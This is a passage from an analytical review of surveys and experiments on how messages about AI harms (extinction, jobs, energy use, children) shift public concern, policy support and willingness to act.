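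About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 answered it afterward. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The table gives their estimates of the risk if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, and their views on whether reducing that risk should be a global priority.

| Answers of the 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
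| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as the estimate. The median could therefore rise from 50% only by jumping to 70%, even if few people changed their answer. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The mean rose by about six points, which is a better measure of the change.

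Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93% before the event, so it had almost no room to rise. It reached 96%, an increase of about two people. Strong agreement grew more, by about 11 people.

The audience had chosen to come, so its views are weak evidence of what other people think. Its average estimate was already 50.5% before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%, although their question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. In a national poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about a global priority, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

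Self-selection also affects the change in people's views, but the direction is unclear. People who come to such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, which would make the rise larger than among the general public. Or they may have heard most of the argument already, which would make it smaller. There is some support for the second possibility, since the average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject before, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal.

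However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People the talk had just persuaded might have decided they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern. Only ten people described themselves as experts, and the fall in their estimates came from two of them.

Without a control group, the surveys can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from a wish to please the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been about four points instead of six. Both researchers had also taken part in the event they were evaluating.

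If a future talk has more applicants than seats, the organisers could fix most of this with a lottery. They would survey all applicants, admit some at random, and survey both groups again a week later. Those not admitted would be the control group, and the delay would show whether the effect lasted beyond the evening.

### From worry to support for rules

Only Roniger measured worry and support for particular policies in the same experiment. Ward's team reports results only for concern. The Harvard question about a global priority is closer to policy, but someone can agree with it without supporting a regulator, a pause or any other policy, or ranking AI above other problems.

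Experiments on other subjects suggest that stories about individual victims may not increase support for policy. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. Sol Hart found that readers of a story about many polar bears supported climate policy more than readers of a story about one. A story about an individual may lead people to hold that individual responsible. A reader who learns that a chatbot harmed one user might blame the user for trusting it, but blame the company after seeing figures for thousands of users.

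In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) compared how appeals about individuals and groups affect emotion, donations, policy support and volunteering. They showed 924 Americans a charity appeal about single mothers in poverty in the United States or Kenya. The appeal described one mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother alongside the millions. They expected the single mother to bring in more donations and the millions to win more support for policy, but found no significant difference between individual and group appeals on any outcome. A second experiment with 1,085 people, which also varied the pictures, gave the same result.

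Hart and colleagues note that a famous earlier experiment compared a story about one child, with a photograph, to bullet points about millions of people, with no photograph. Some of the effect may have come from the photograph or the storytelling. Their own experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 230 people per version, comparisons between two versions had a margin of error of roughly 0.18 standard deviations, and the advantage Ward found was only about 0.1.

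People can also become more emotional without becoming more willing to give. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made people more emotional in all three experiments that measured emotion, but it didn't make them willing to donate more in any of the four that tested this. In one experiment, a personal letter from parents to a child with cancer stirred more emotion than a description of a hospital's work but brought in smaller donations. Ward's result for concern is therefore a poor basis for predicting donations to AI campaigns or support for AI laws.

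With AI, too, people who worry about a risk don't always support policies to address it. Roniger notes that Republicans saw more risk in AI than other Americans but were less supportive of regulating it. Making people more afraid is unlikely to win over those who already see the danger but distrust the agency that would deal with it.

The focus group results were similar. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives mistrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that the government could enforce them, and one woman asked who would be regulating the regulators. A more frightening account of the danger would not have answered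 her doubt about whether regulation would work.

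## News about jobs, energy use and social effects

In the American focus groups, some people who liked the proposed rules for AI doubted that the government could enforce them. Near-term harms might be easier to campaign on, because governments already tax companies, retrain workers and limit pollution, so readers can picture a remedy. Three large experiments tested how people react to accounts of AI's effects on society, the environment and jobs. In each, bad news made people somewhat more supportive of government action in general, but had less consistent effects on their support for particular policies.

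### Favourable and unfavourable articles

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and published the results in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and everyone outside the control group also read a mock news article of just over 400 words. The favourable article described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, facial recognition that improves public safety, and lessons fitted to each pupil. The unfavourable article covered the same subjects but warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

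Both articles changed what people expected from AI. Participants rated its future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The favourable article raised the average by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.80. Support for developing AI further rose by 0.24 points and fell by 0.67. The one-sentence texts that Bingaman and colleagues tested in 2020 had no significant effect compared with no text, so length and detail probably matter. (Palm and colleagues print the same two figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question about whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. One pair may be a copying error.)

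The unfavourable article changed views about regulation about a quarter as much as it changed expectations. People who read it rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than the control group did (approximate 95% interval 0.05 to 0.37). The favourable article had no significant effect on this rating, although the researchers had predicted that it would reduce support for regulation. Participants rated only how important regulation is, so someone who moves from 5 to 6 may still oppose a particular law.

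Palm and colleagues also report that the unfavourable article reduced trust in science by 0.22 points. "Trust" may be the wrong word, because the question was whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone who has just read about new problems created by AI could move towards the second answer without trusting scientists any less. The article also raised agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. This is closer to a policy preference, since it implies slowing down, but the question did not specify who should enforce the delay.

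The comparison with the control group may have been distorted because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and they could not apply that test to people who had no article to read. If hasty readers care less about AI, some of the difference comes from removing them. Comparing the two article groups largely avoids this problem, and their expectations differed by 1.2 points. But each article combined several subjects, so the results can't show whether jobs, surveillance or schools had the most influence.

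### Energy use and energy savings

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of information on a single topic, AI and energy use. Their preregistered experiment had a final sample of 2,142 Americans from Prolific. The control group read nothing, and everyone else read one paragraph. The positive version reported that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative version reported that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Half the readers of each version were told that the information came from a scientist, and half that it came from a news article.

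Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Some participants may have repeated the text's claims instead of giving their own views, because they also had to report what the text claimed on a scale of the same length.

The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on another 200-point scale, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract presents both as effects, but the fall was not significant even by the researchers' own one-sided test (P = 0.069). A one-sided test looks for a change only in the predicted direction and gives half the usual P value when the change goes that way. Using it was legitimate because the researchers had registered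 the directions in advance, but it makes the evidence look stronger than the two-sided tests used in most of the other experiments on AI would. Two-sided tests give P values of 0.053 for the rise and 0.138 for the fall. Without adjustment for age, earlier use of AI and other characteristics, the rise is 4.9 points, with a two-sided P value of 0.10.

The two effects on regulation were therefore roughly similar in size, and both are uncertain. The effects on subsidies look less similar. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether the government should financially support heating and cooling systems that use AI. Support rose by 15.4 points after the positive text and fell by 6.3 after the negative one, though the fall was not significant without the adjustments. The positive text changed support more than twice as much as the negative text, even though the negative text had changed beliefs about the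 environment more.

The researchers suggest that this happened because the positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidy would pay for, while the negative text was about AI in general. This explanation is convincing, since learning that chatbots use a lot of electricity gives a reader little reason to oppose a subsidy for smart heating. To test whether good and bad news differ in strength, researchers would need a policy that is equally relevant to both texts, such as a limit on the electricity that data centres may use. The asymmetry may also be due to chance. The effects on subsidies differ in size by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

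The source of the message made little difference. The warning raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and by 3.3 when it came from a news article, but chance could easily explain that gap. The source had a significant effect on only one outcome, people's preference for a fridge with AI.

After reading the negative text, people also expected to use chatbots less over the next six months (by 9.3 points), but they were no less interested in household appliances with AI. The positive text made AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines more attractive. People may find it easier to imagine using a chatbot less than to decide what the law should require of the company that runs it.

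The control group was probably more favourable to AI than Americans in general. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and nearly twice as many expected AI to hurt the environment as to help it. The average person in the control group used chatbots more than once or twice a week, and 18% paid for one. Bad news might have less effect on people who have already heard it.

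### Speeches about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the three experiments in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Their preregistered study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

The researchers first tested what people knew, paying a small bonus for correct answers. In the control group, only about 12% came within five of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Another question asked whether systems such as ChatGPT predict patterns, follow predefined rules or replicate how the human brain works. Only 24% chose the correct answer, that they predict patterns. Random guessing would have given 33%, so people seem to have had a mistaken idea rather than none. Two thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

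Everyone outside the control group then read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Because every speech included a promise, the experiment tested political messages rather than information alone.

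In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer. Its effect on support for intervention varied by country, from 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States to 2.7 in Germany, where it was not statistically significant.

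Respondents also chose any number of preferred policies from a list of nine. The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, among the 10,877 people who said they had paid full attention. An asterisk marks differences from the control group that are statistically significant at the usual threshold.

| Policy | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
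| Any intervention | −1.5 | +5.5* | +7.8* |
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4* |
| Stricter regulation or break-up of big technology companies | +2.4* | +4.8* | +2.5* |
| Redistribution, such as a basic income or unemployment benefits | +2.7* | +2.9* | +2.7* |
| Education and training | +5.7* | +5.1* | +3.3* |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8* | +3.9* | +0.4 |

Oddly, a speech praising automation raised support for redistribution as much as one warning about lost jobs. A likely reason is that the speeches changed who stayed in the survey. People had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue, and some gave up. Those who remained may have been more patient than the control group and ticked more policies. Battiston and colleagues got much the same results after reweighting the groups by age, education, income and similar characteristics, but such weights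 can't correct for a difference in patience.

Comparing the pessimistic speech with the optimistic one largely avoids this problem. People who read the pessimistic speech were about 9 points more likely to want intervention, 4 points more likely to choose a tax on robots and 3 points less likely to choose tax credits for innovation. Support for redistribution and for constraints on big technology companies was almost identical between the two groups. The speeches therefore modestly changed support for one policy that would restrict automation, but did not change support for compensating people who lose from it.

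When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed measurably in their demand for intervention or any specific policy. With a sample of that size, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 5 points, so a small part of the original 6.7-point effect could have remained undetected. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

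### Signing a petition about jobs

Battiston and colleagues also put three petitions on Change.org, one for promoting automation and AI, one for protecting workers and one for doing both, and asked participants whether they would sign one. At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to the petition they had chosen. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Some of that gap may come from the delay, since the polling company did not let the researchers show the link right after the question.

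The pessimistic speech, in which a politician warned about lost jobs, raised demand for intervention but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The paper's title, which states that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", is therefore too broad.

The pessimistic speech did, however, make people over 65 7.7 points more likely to choose the petition for protecting workers. The researchers examined a dozen subgroups, but this result is strong enough to remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most people of that age have no job to lose, so they were probably worried about other people's work.

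### The three experiments compared

The next table shows the effects of the texts compared with no text. The figures for robot taxes and redistribution again come from the attentive respondents.

| Experiment | Text | Belief or concern | Regulation or intervention | Other policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen | Risks of AI | Expected effects: −0.80 (1 to 7) | Importance of regulation: +0.21 (1 to 7) | Support for development: −0.67 |
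| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen | Benefits of AI | Expected effects: +0.40 | No significant change | Support for development: +0.24 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's energy use | Effect on environment: −29.4 (−100 to 100) | Stricter environmental rules: +5.4 | Subsidies: −6.3 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Energy savings from AI | Effect on environment: +20.5 | Stricter environmental rules: −4.2 (not significant) | Subsidies: +15.4 |
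| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic speech on jobs | Mention job losses: +12.1 points | Want intervention: +6.7 points | Robot tax: +2.4 points; redistribution: +2.7 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic speech on jobs | Mention job losses: −2.9 points | Want intervention: −2.6 points | Robot tax: −1.6 points (not significant); redistribution: +2.7 points |

On a rough common scale, bad news raised demand for regulation or intervention by 0.12 standard deviations in the *Science Communication* experiment, 0.11 in the energy experiment and 0.14 in the jobs experiment. The similar results are encouraging because the experiments covered different harms and used different questions, but the effects are small. In the energy experiment, beliefs about the environment changed by about half a standard deviation, more than four times as much as support for regulation.

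Good news had weaker effects on support for regulation. The share of people wanting intervention either didn't change significantly or fell by up to 2.6 points. A company that advertises the benefits of AI may therefore make people like the technology more without much reducing their wish for rules. Participants in the three experiments didn't rank jobs against energy use as reasons to act, and the results don't show which subject would be more useful to campaigners.

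### Other experiments on job loss

Two more experiments found that information about jobs changed how people felt about automation but not which policies they wanted. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

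UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast, not those with nearer dates, significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The experiment had 2,440 participants and, with the forecasts combined, roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a policy effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Its null result on policy is therefore some evidence against an effect of that size, but doesn't rule one out.

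Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to judge a firm that introduces labour-saving technology. Some read only about the jobs and wages that workers would lose, and others also read about possible benefits. Those who read about benefits thought the firm's decision was fairer, especially when the benefit was a 20% to 50% fall in prices. But support for policies such as retraining, a basic income and a tax on automation was the same in all the groups. Every group read about job losses, so the experiment could not show whether reading about them had changed support for these policies.

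Two experiments are exceptions. Magistro and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jeffrey in which politicised rhetoric about automation persuaded people that the resulting inequality would be unfair, which increased support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that showed workers videos of a language model doing their most frequent work task. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

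### Why a present harm may leave policy preferences unchanged

A warning about AI gives people a reason to want action, but it may not specify which action. The politician in the pessimistic speech promised to protect workers without saying how. People who agreed with him could easily support intervention, but would then have to judge for themselves whether a robot tax or a higher minimum wage would help. The policy effects in these experiments were clearest when the text was closely related to the policy, as with energy savings and subsidies for smart heating, or automation and a robot tax.

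Many of the other policies are much older than the current debate about AI. People have argued about the minimum wage and unemployment benefits for decades, and their answers probably depend on their politics, their income and their view of government. News about AI is only one more consideration. It should have more influence on policies that people have never thought about, which may be why it changed opinion of the heating subsidy so easily. The control group's average rating of that subsidy was close to the middle of the scale.

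People may also see job losses as somebody else's problem. Ladreit found that a text about automation made respondents more anxious about American jobs but not about their own occupations. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Self-interest may help to explain why videos of a worker's own task changed support for restrictions, but it can't fully explain demand for intervention, because the pessimistic speech raised that demand without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs.

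Support for regulation may have risen little in the experiments partly because it was already high. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found broad support for regulating AI, with no differences between occupations or political ideologies. But a third of the control group in the jobs experiment did not want intervention, which left room for an increase much larger than 6.7 points. The survey also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. This is a correlation, and the small effects in the experiments suggest that raising people's perception of risk will not increase their support by a matching amount.

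The political debate may not yet offer people many policies to support. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash, in which voters demand concrete and punitive policies. The essay notes that American bills on AI and work mostly concern surveillance and automated decisions about hiring and firing, and that none addresses mass displacement. It predicts a backlash only if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and the public blames AI, though it acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary. If this is right, experiments that describe job losses in advance will understate how people would react to losing their jobs, but would still be a fair guide to the effect a news story or speech can have now.

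A trial by Cornell University researchers Bottan and Preuss (2026), *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, could help separate some of these explanations. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. They would then measure support for redistribution separately from support for rules on AI. Half of the participants would see "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions, to test whether people apply what they have learned only when reminded of AI. The trial registry listed no results as of late October 2026.

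## Which harms move people to act

In the jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than actually did. Campaigners who want signatures, letters to politicians or votes need to know which harms make people act, as well as which worry them. Two organisations have each compared several harms in a single test. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, tested messages on Americans in October 2025. The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a trial in Britain in March 2026. Extinction came last in both. Jobs came first in the American test and had a middling score in the British one.

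### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

For the Seismic test, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They had 1,063 Americans from five online panels compare the messages on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

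The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and the least compelling message in each.

The forced choice avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that people give most messages a high score. For example, Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, reports that Britons rated messages about copyright protection, investment in infrastructure and safeguards for workers between 71 and 76 out of 100. It is hard to choose a campaign on the basis of a five-point range. (Stone's test can't show which harms move people in any case, because its messages proposed policies, and people rated how persuasive they were.)

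The number of times each message appeared follows from the design:

- Messages shown to each person: 15 × 4 = 60
- Appearances of each message per person: 60 / 18 ≈ 3.3
- Appearances of each theme per person: 3 × 60 / 18 = 10
- Appearances of each message in the whole sample: 1,063 × 60 / 18 ≈ 3,543

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message appeared 3,543 times and people picked it as most compelling 1,150 times and least compelling 700 times. Its score would be (1,150 − 700) / 3,543, or about +13 on a scale from −100 to +100. If everyone picked at random, each message would get about 886 picks of each kind and score roughly zero. Researchers often instead fit a statistical model that accounts for the other messages on the screen. When the computer mixes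 the messages at random, both methods usually give much the same ranking.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score in the Seismic test, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling more often than most compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

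Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance would typically change its score by only one or two points. The choice of messages matters more, because each theme had only three. One mental health message, in which somebody called AI "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real, scored badly enough to pull the theme's average from zero to below zero. Scores for the children's messages varied least, so that theme's result depends less on how the researchers worded them.

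The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics". That is slightly too strong, because the theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. Young adults might respond better to warnings about extinction than older adults do, but the sample probably includes only about 120 people under 25, so their ranking is uncertain and worth checking with a larger group.

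### What a ranking cannot measure

Every question in a MaxDiff test produces one winner and one loser, so the simple scores for all the messages add up to about zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. The scores therefore don't show whether the extinction message, which scored below zero, put people off or whether the jobs message, which scored above zero, persuaded anyone.

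Ranking messages doesn't show how many people each one moves to act. If the jobs message led 30 in every 100 readers to sign a petition and the extinction message led 25 to sign, a campaigner could use either. If the numbers were 3 and 1, neither message would be much use, but the jobs message would still rank first. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure an outcome such as signing and include a group that reads no message.

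The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. A message can seem compelling because it describes something people already worry about, without making them more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found some evidence of this in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

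Showing the messages side by side may have weakened the extinction message in particular. A warning about the end of humanity can look far-fetched next to one about losing a job, and a reader who saw it alone in a newspaper might take it more seriously. The comparison could also have strengthened the message, since extinction is the largest danger on the list.

The ranking also cannot show whether two messages reinforce each other. Someone who has just read about job losses may find it easier to believe that AI could get out of control, but she can still pick only one message as most compelling. Researchers could test for reinforcement by showing one group the jobs message, another the extinction message, a third both and a fourth neither. The messages reinforce each other if seeing both increases signatures by more than the sum of their separate effects.

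An average score can also hide a committed minority. If 10% of people always picked a certain extinction message as most compelling, while everyone else picked it as most compelling 10% of the time and as least compelling 30% of the time, its average score would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8. The message would appear to fail, yet a tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people, far more than a protest movement needs. Each respondent saw ten messages on existential risk, counting repeats, so the existing data could give a rough idea of whether such a minority exists.

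Seismic's earlier survey, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, suggests that the people most likely to act may have unusual concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call World Guardians, who vote, sign petitions and tend to be fairly affluent. Members of this group feel that their own jobs are relatively safe, and 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare. A message about weapons might get more signatures from them than one about jobs, but this is a guess because the American message test used a different sample.

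### Why extinction may have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction warnings, all based on research in other fields:

- **Defensiveness about death.** People who are reminded that they will die often protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on to what they already believe.
- **Poor grasp of exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If an ability doubles every six months, it will be 1,024 times as great after five years. Somebody who expects the first six months' gain to repeat each time would predict 11 times.
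- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test provides a little evidence against the explanation that thoughts of death make people defensive. Like extinction, weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The death of everyone may provoke more defensiveness than the death of many, but the explanation would then need evidence specific to extinction.

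The test does not show whether understanding exponential growth affects how people rank extinction, because nobody measured how well respondents understood it. Researchers could quiz people briefly on doubling and see whether those who do well rank extinction higher. Better still, they could first teach doubling to a random half of the sample.

The ranking fits the third explanation best, since most people can easily relate jobs and children to their own lives. But the strongest response to both themes came from people over 65 with adult children, and most people of that age have retired. People without children also ranked the children's theme second. Personal reference can explain these results only if it includes concern for relatives and even strangers, which makes it hard to say what would count as impersonal. Inequality and mental health are also part of everyday life, yet they ranked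 below weapons that hardly any American has encountered.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated it less likely than present harms, and someone who doesn't expect a disaster has little reason to write to a politician about it. Researchers could check this by asking respondents how likely they think each harm is. If extinction still came last among people who consider it likely, one of the psychological explanations would be more plausible.

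Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and after the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose death became a leading example of the danger of chatbots. The researchers think his story affected people because it was vivid and every parent could imagine it.

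That may be right, but searches for "AI suicide" also peaked after a Belgian man died in 2023 and after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024, without a comparable rise in searches for "AI regulation". Something else about August 2025 must have mattered. Perhaps there was more coverage, or journalists were already discussing new laws. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation, and that they have no direct experimental evidence for their explanations in the case of AI.

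The researchers' jobs are relevant to how much weight the test deserves. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. They wrote the messages themselves and use the test to argue for campaigning on present harms. Writers who expect messages about jobs to do best may put more care into them without noticing. But the researchers also want governments to act on catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the messages about extinction to do badly. An independent team could settle the matter cheaply by asking people on each side of the dispute to write the messages for their own theme.

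### The Social Change Lab trial

The Social Change Lab's trial should say more about action, because it measured willingness to act after people had read about a harm and also offered them a real petition. The trial was randomised and preregistered, and 3,467 British adults took part. The figures given here are second-hand. They come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post from 2026 by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with present harms, and not from the Lab's own report. The post gives these scores for willingness to act:

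| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post doesn't explain the scale. The Lab most likely set the most effective harm to 100 and scaled the others to match. The scores can't be average ratings from 0 to 100, because environmental harm could average 100 only if every reader gave the highest answer. The meaning of zero is less clear. If it stands for the willingness of people who read nothing about AI, then reading about extinction had about a seventh of the effect of reading about environmental harm. If zero means something else, the ratio between the two scores isn't meaningful.

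A scale like this also doesn't show how large the effects were. If the environmental text raised willingness to act by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for such a short text, the other scores would correspond to increases of about 0.12 for jobs, 0.08 for relationships and 0.03 for extinction. The scores would still be 100, 58, 38 and 14 if the environmental text had raised willingness by only 0.05, but then none of the harms would have made much difference.

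The uncertainty is hard to judge without knowing the group sizes. If the Lab divided its sample into eight equal groups, each would have had about 430 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.13 standard deviations. Under the more generous assumption above, environmental harm would be clearly ahead of extinction (by 0.17). Its lead over jobs (0.08) and the lead of jobs over relationships (0.04) could both be due to chance. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the order in between.

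According to the post, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. That is surprisingly high compared with the 3% who signed in the jobs experiment. How each study defined signing could explain part of the gap, because clicking a link is much easier than entering and confirming a name and email address.

The post gives only the overall figure for the petition, so it does not show which harm produced the most signatures. It also gives no rate for people who read about no harm, and many Britons might sign a petition for AI regulation without reading anything first. With groups of 430 and a signing rate of about 25%, the margin of error for a comparison between two harms would be about 6 percentage points. The Lab could therefore have missed a difference between 24% and 28%, which would matter a great deal to a campaign with a million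 readers.

The post's account also needs some care because it misreports a source. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction fails to move people because a story needs somebody to rescue, but their third explanation is the lack of personal reference. The idea is still interesting, but the post may contain errors about other sources too.

### Jobs in the two tests

The two results for jobs conflict less than they seem to. Environmental harm ranked first in Britain but was not among the six themes in Seismic's American test. If it had been, jobs might have come second there, as they did in Britain. Jobs came well ahead of extinction in both countries. They also came ahead of the closest match to a third shared theme, children in the American test and relationships in the British one.

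The tests also measured different things. A ranking favours harms that people already worry about, while a trial with a control group measures the effect of reading about a harm. Someone who has worried about her job for two years may not become much more willing to act after reading another article about it. Jobs could therefore rank as the most compelling subject but have only a moderate effect in a trial. This also makes the low score for extinction more striking, because most people have thought less about extinction than about jobs and were therefore more open to changing their minds, yet the text about it apparently didn't change them.

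This explanation works only if the Lab's scores measure differences from a control group. If they measure levels of willingness after reading, the more likely reason is the one from Seismic's focus groups, that people see losing a job as their own problem to solve. A data centre that uses up local water is instead a matter for the council or the government.

British survey data support the idea that the harms that concern people more are not always the ones they are more willing to act on. In December 2025, three months before the Lab's trial, Stone asked 2,911 UK adults, including extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies, how concerned they were about 14 possible effects of AI. The table combines the two highest answers for some of these effects.

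| Possible effect of AI | Extremely or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Fake photographs and videos | 77% |
| Threats to children's safety | 58% |
| Replacing low-paying jobs | 55% |
| Taking control of nuclear weapons | 53% |
| Creating bioweapons | 52% |
| Higher energy or water bills | 47% |
| Replacing high-paying jobs | 26% |

More people were highly concerned about low-paying jobs than about higher bills, yet environmental harm made people more willing to act than job losses did. The comparison is rough, since higher bills are only one consequence of AI's use of energy and water, and a text about rivers and wildlife might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, campaigners have a reason not to choose a subject based on a poll about worries.

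"Jobs" also seems to be too broad a label. In the table, concern about low-paying jobs was twice as common as concern about high-paying ones. A message about warehouse workers could therefore get quite different results from one about lawyers, and neither result would be enough to judge how well messages about jobs work in general.

Nationality and timing may also have played a part. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living made American respondents especially sensitive to warnings about jobs. During the Lab's trial in Britain, according to the post, anger about child safety surged in written comments in the week when a scandal peaked over Grok, a chatbot that users had got to produce fake nude images. A test in a different month might have ranked another harm first.

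Environmental harm had no such advantage in the experiments on policy, where texts about energy use and speeches about jobs had effects of similar size. If the Lab's ranking is right, messages about environmental harm may do more to get people to act than to change which rules they want. The same could be true of other harms, but showing this would require a trial that measures both outcomes for each harm.

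### Anger and the belief that action works

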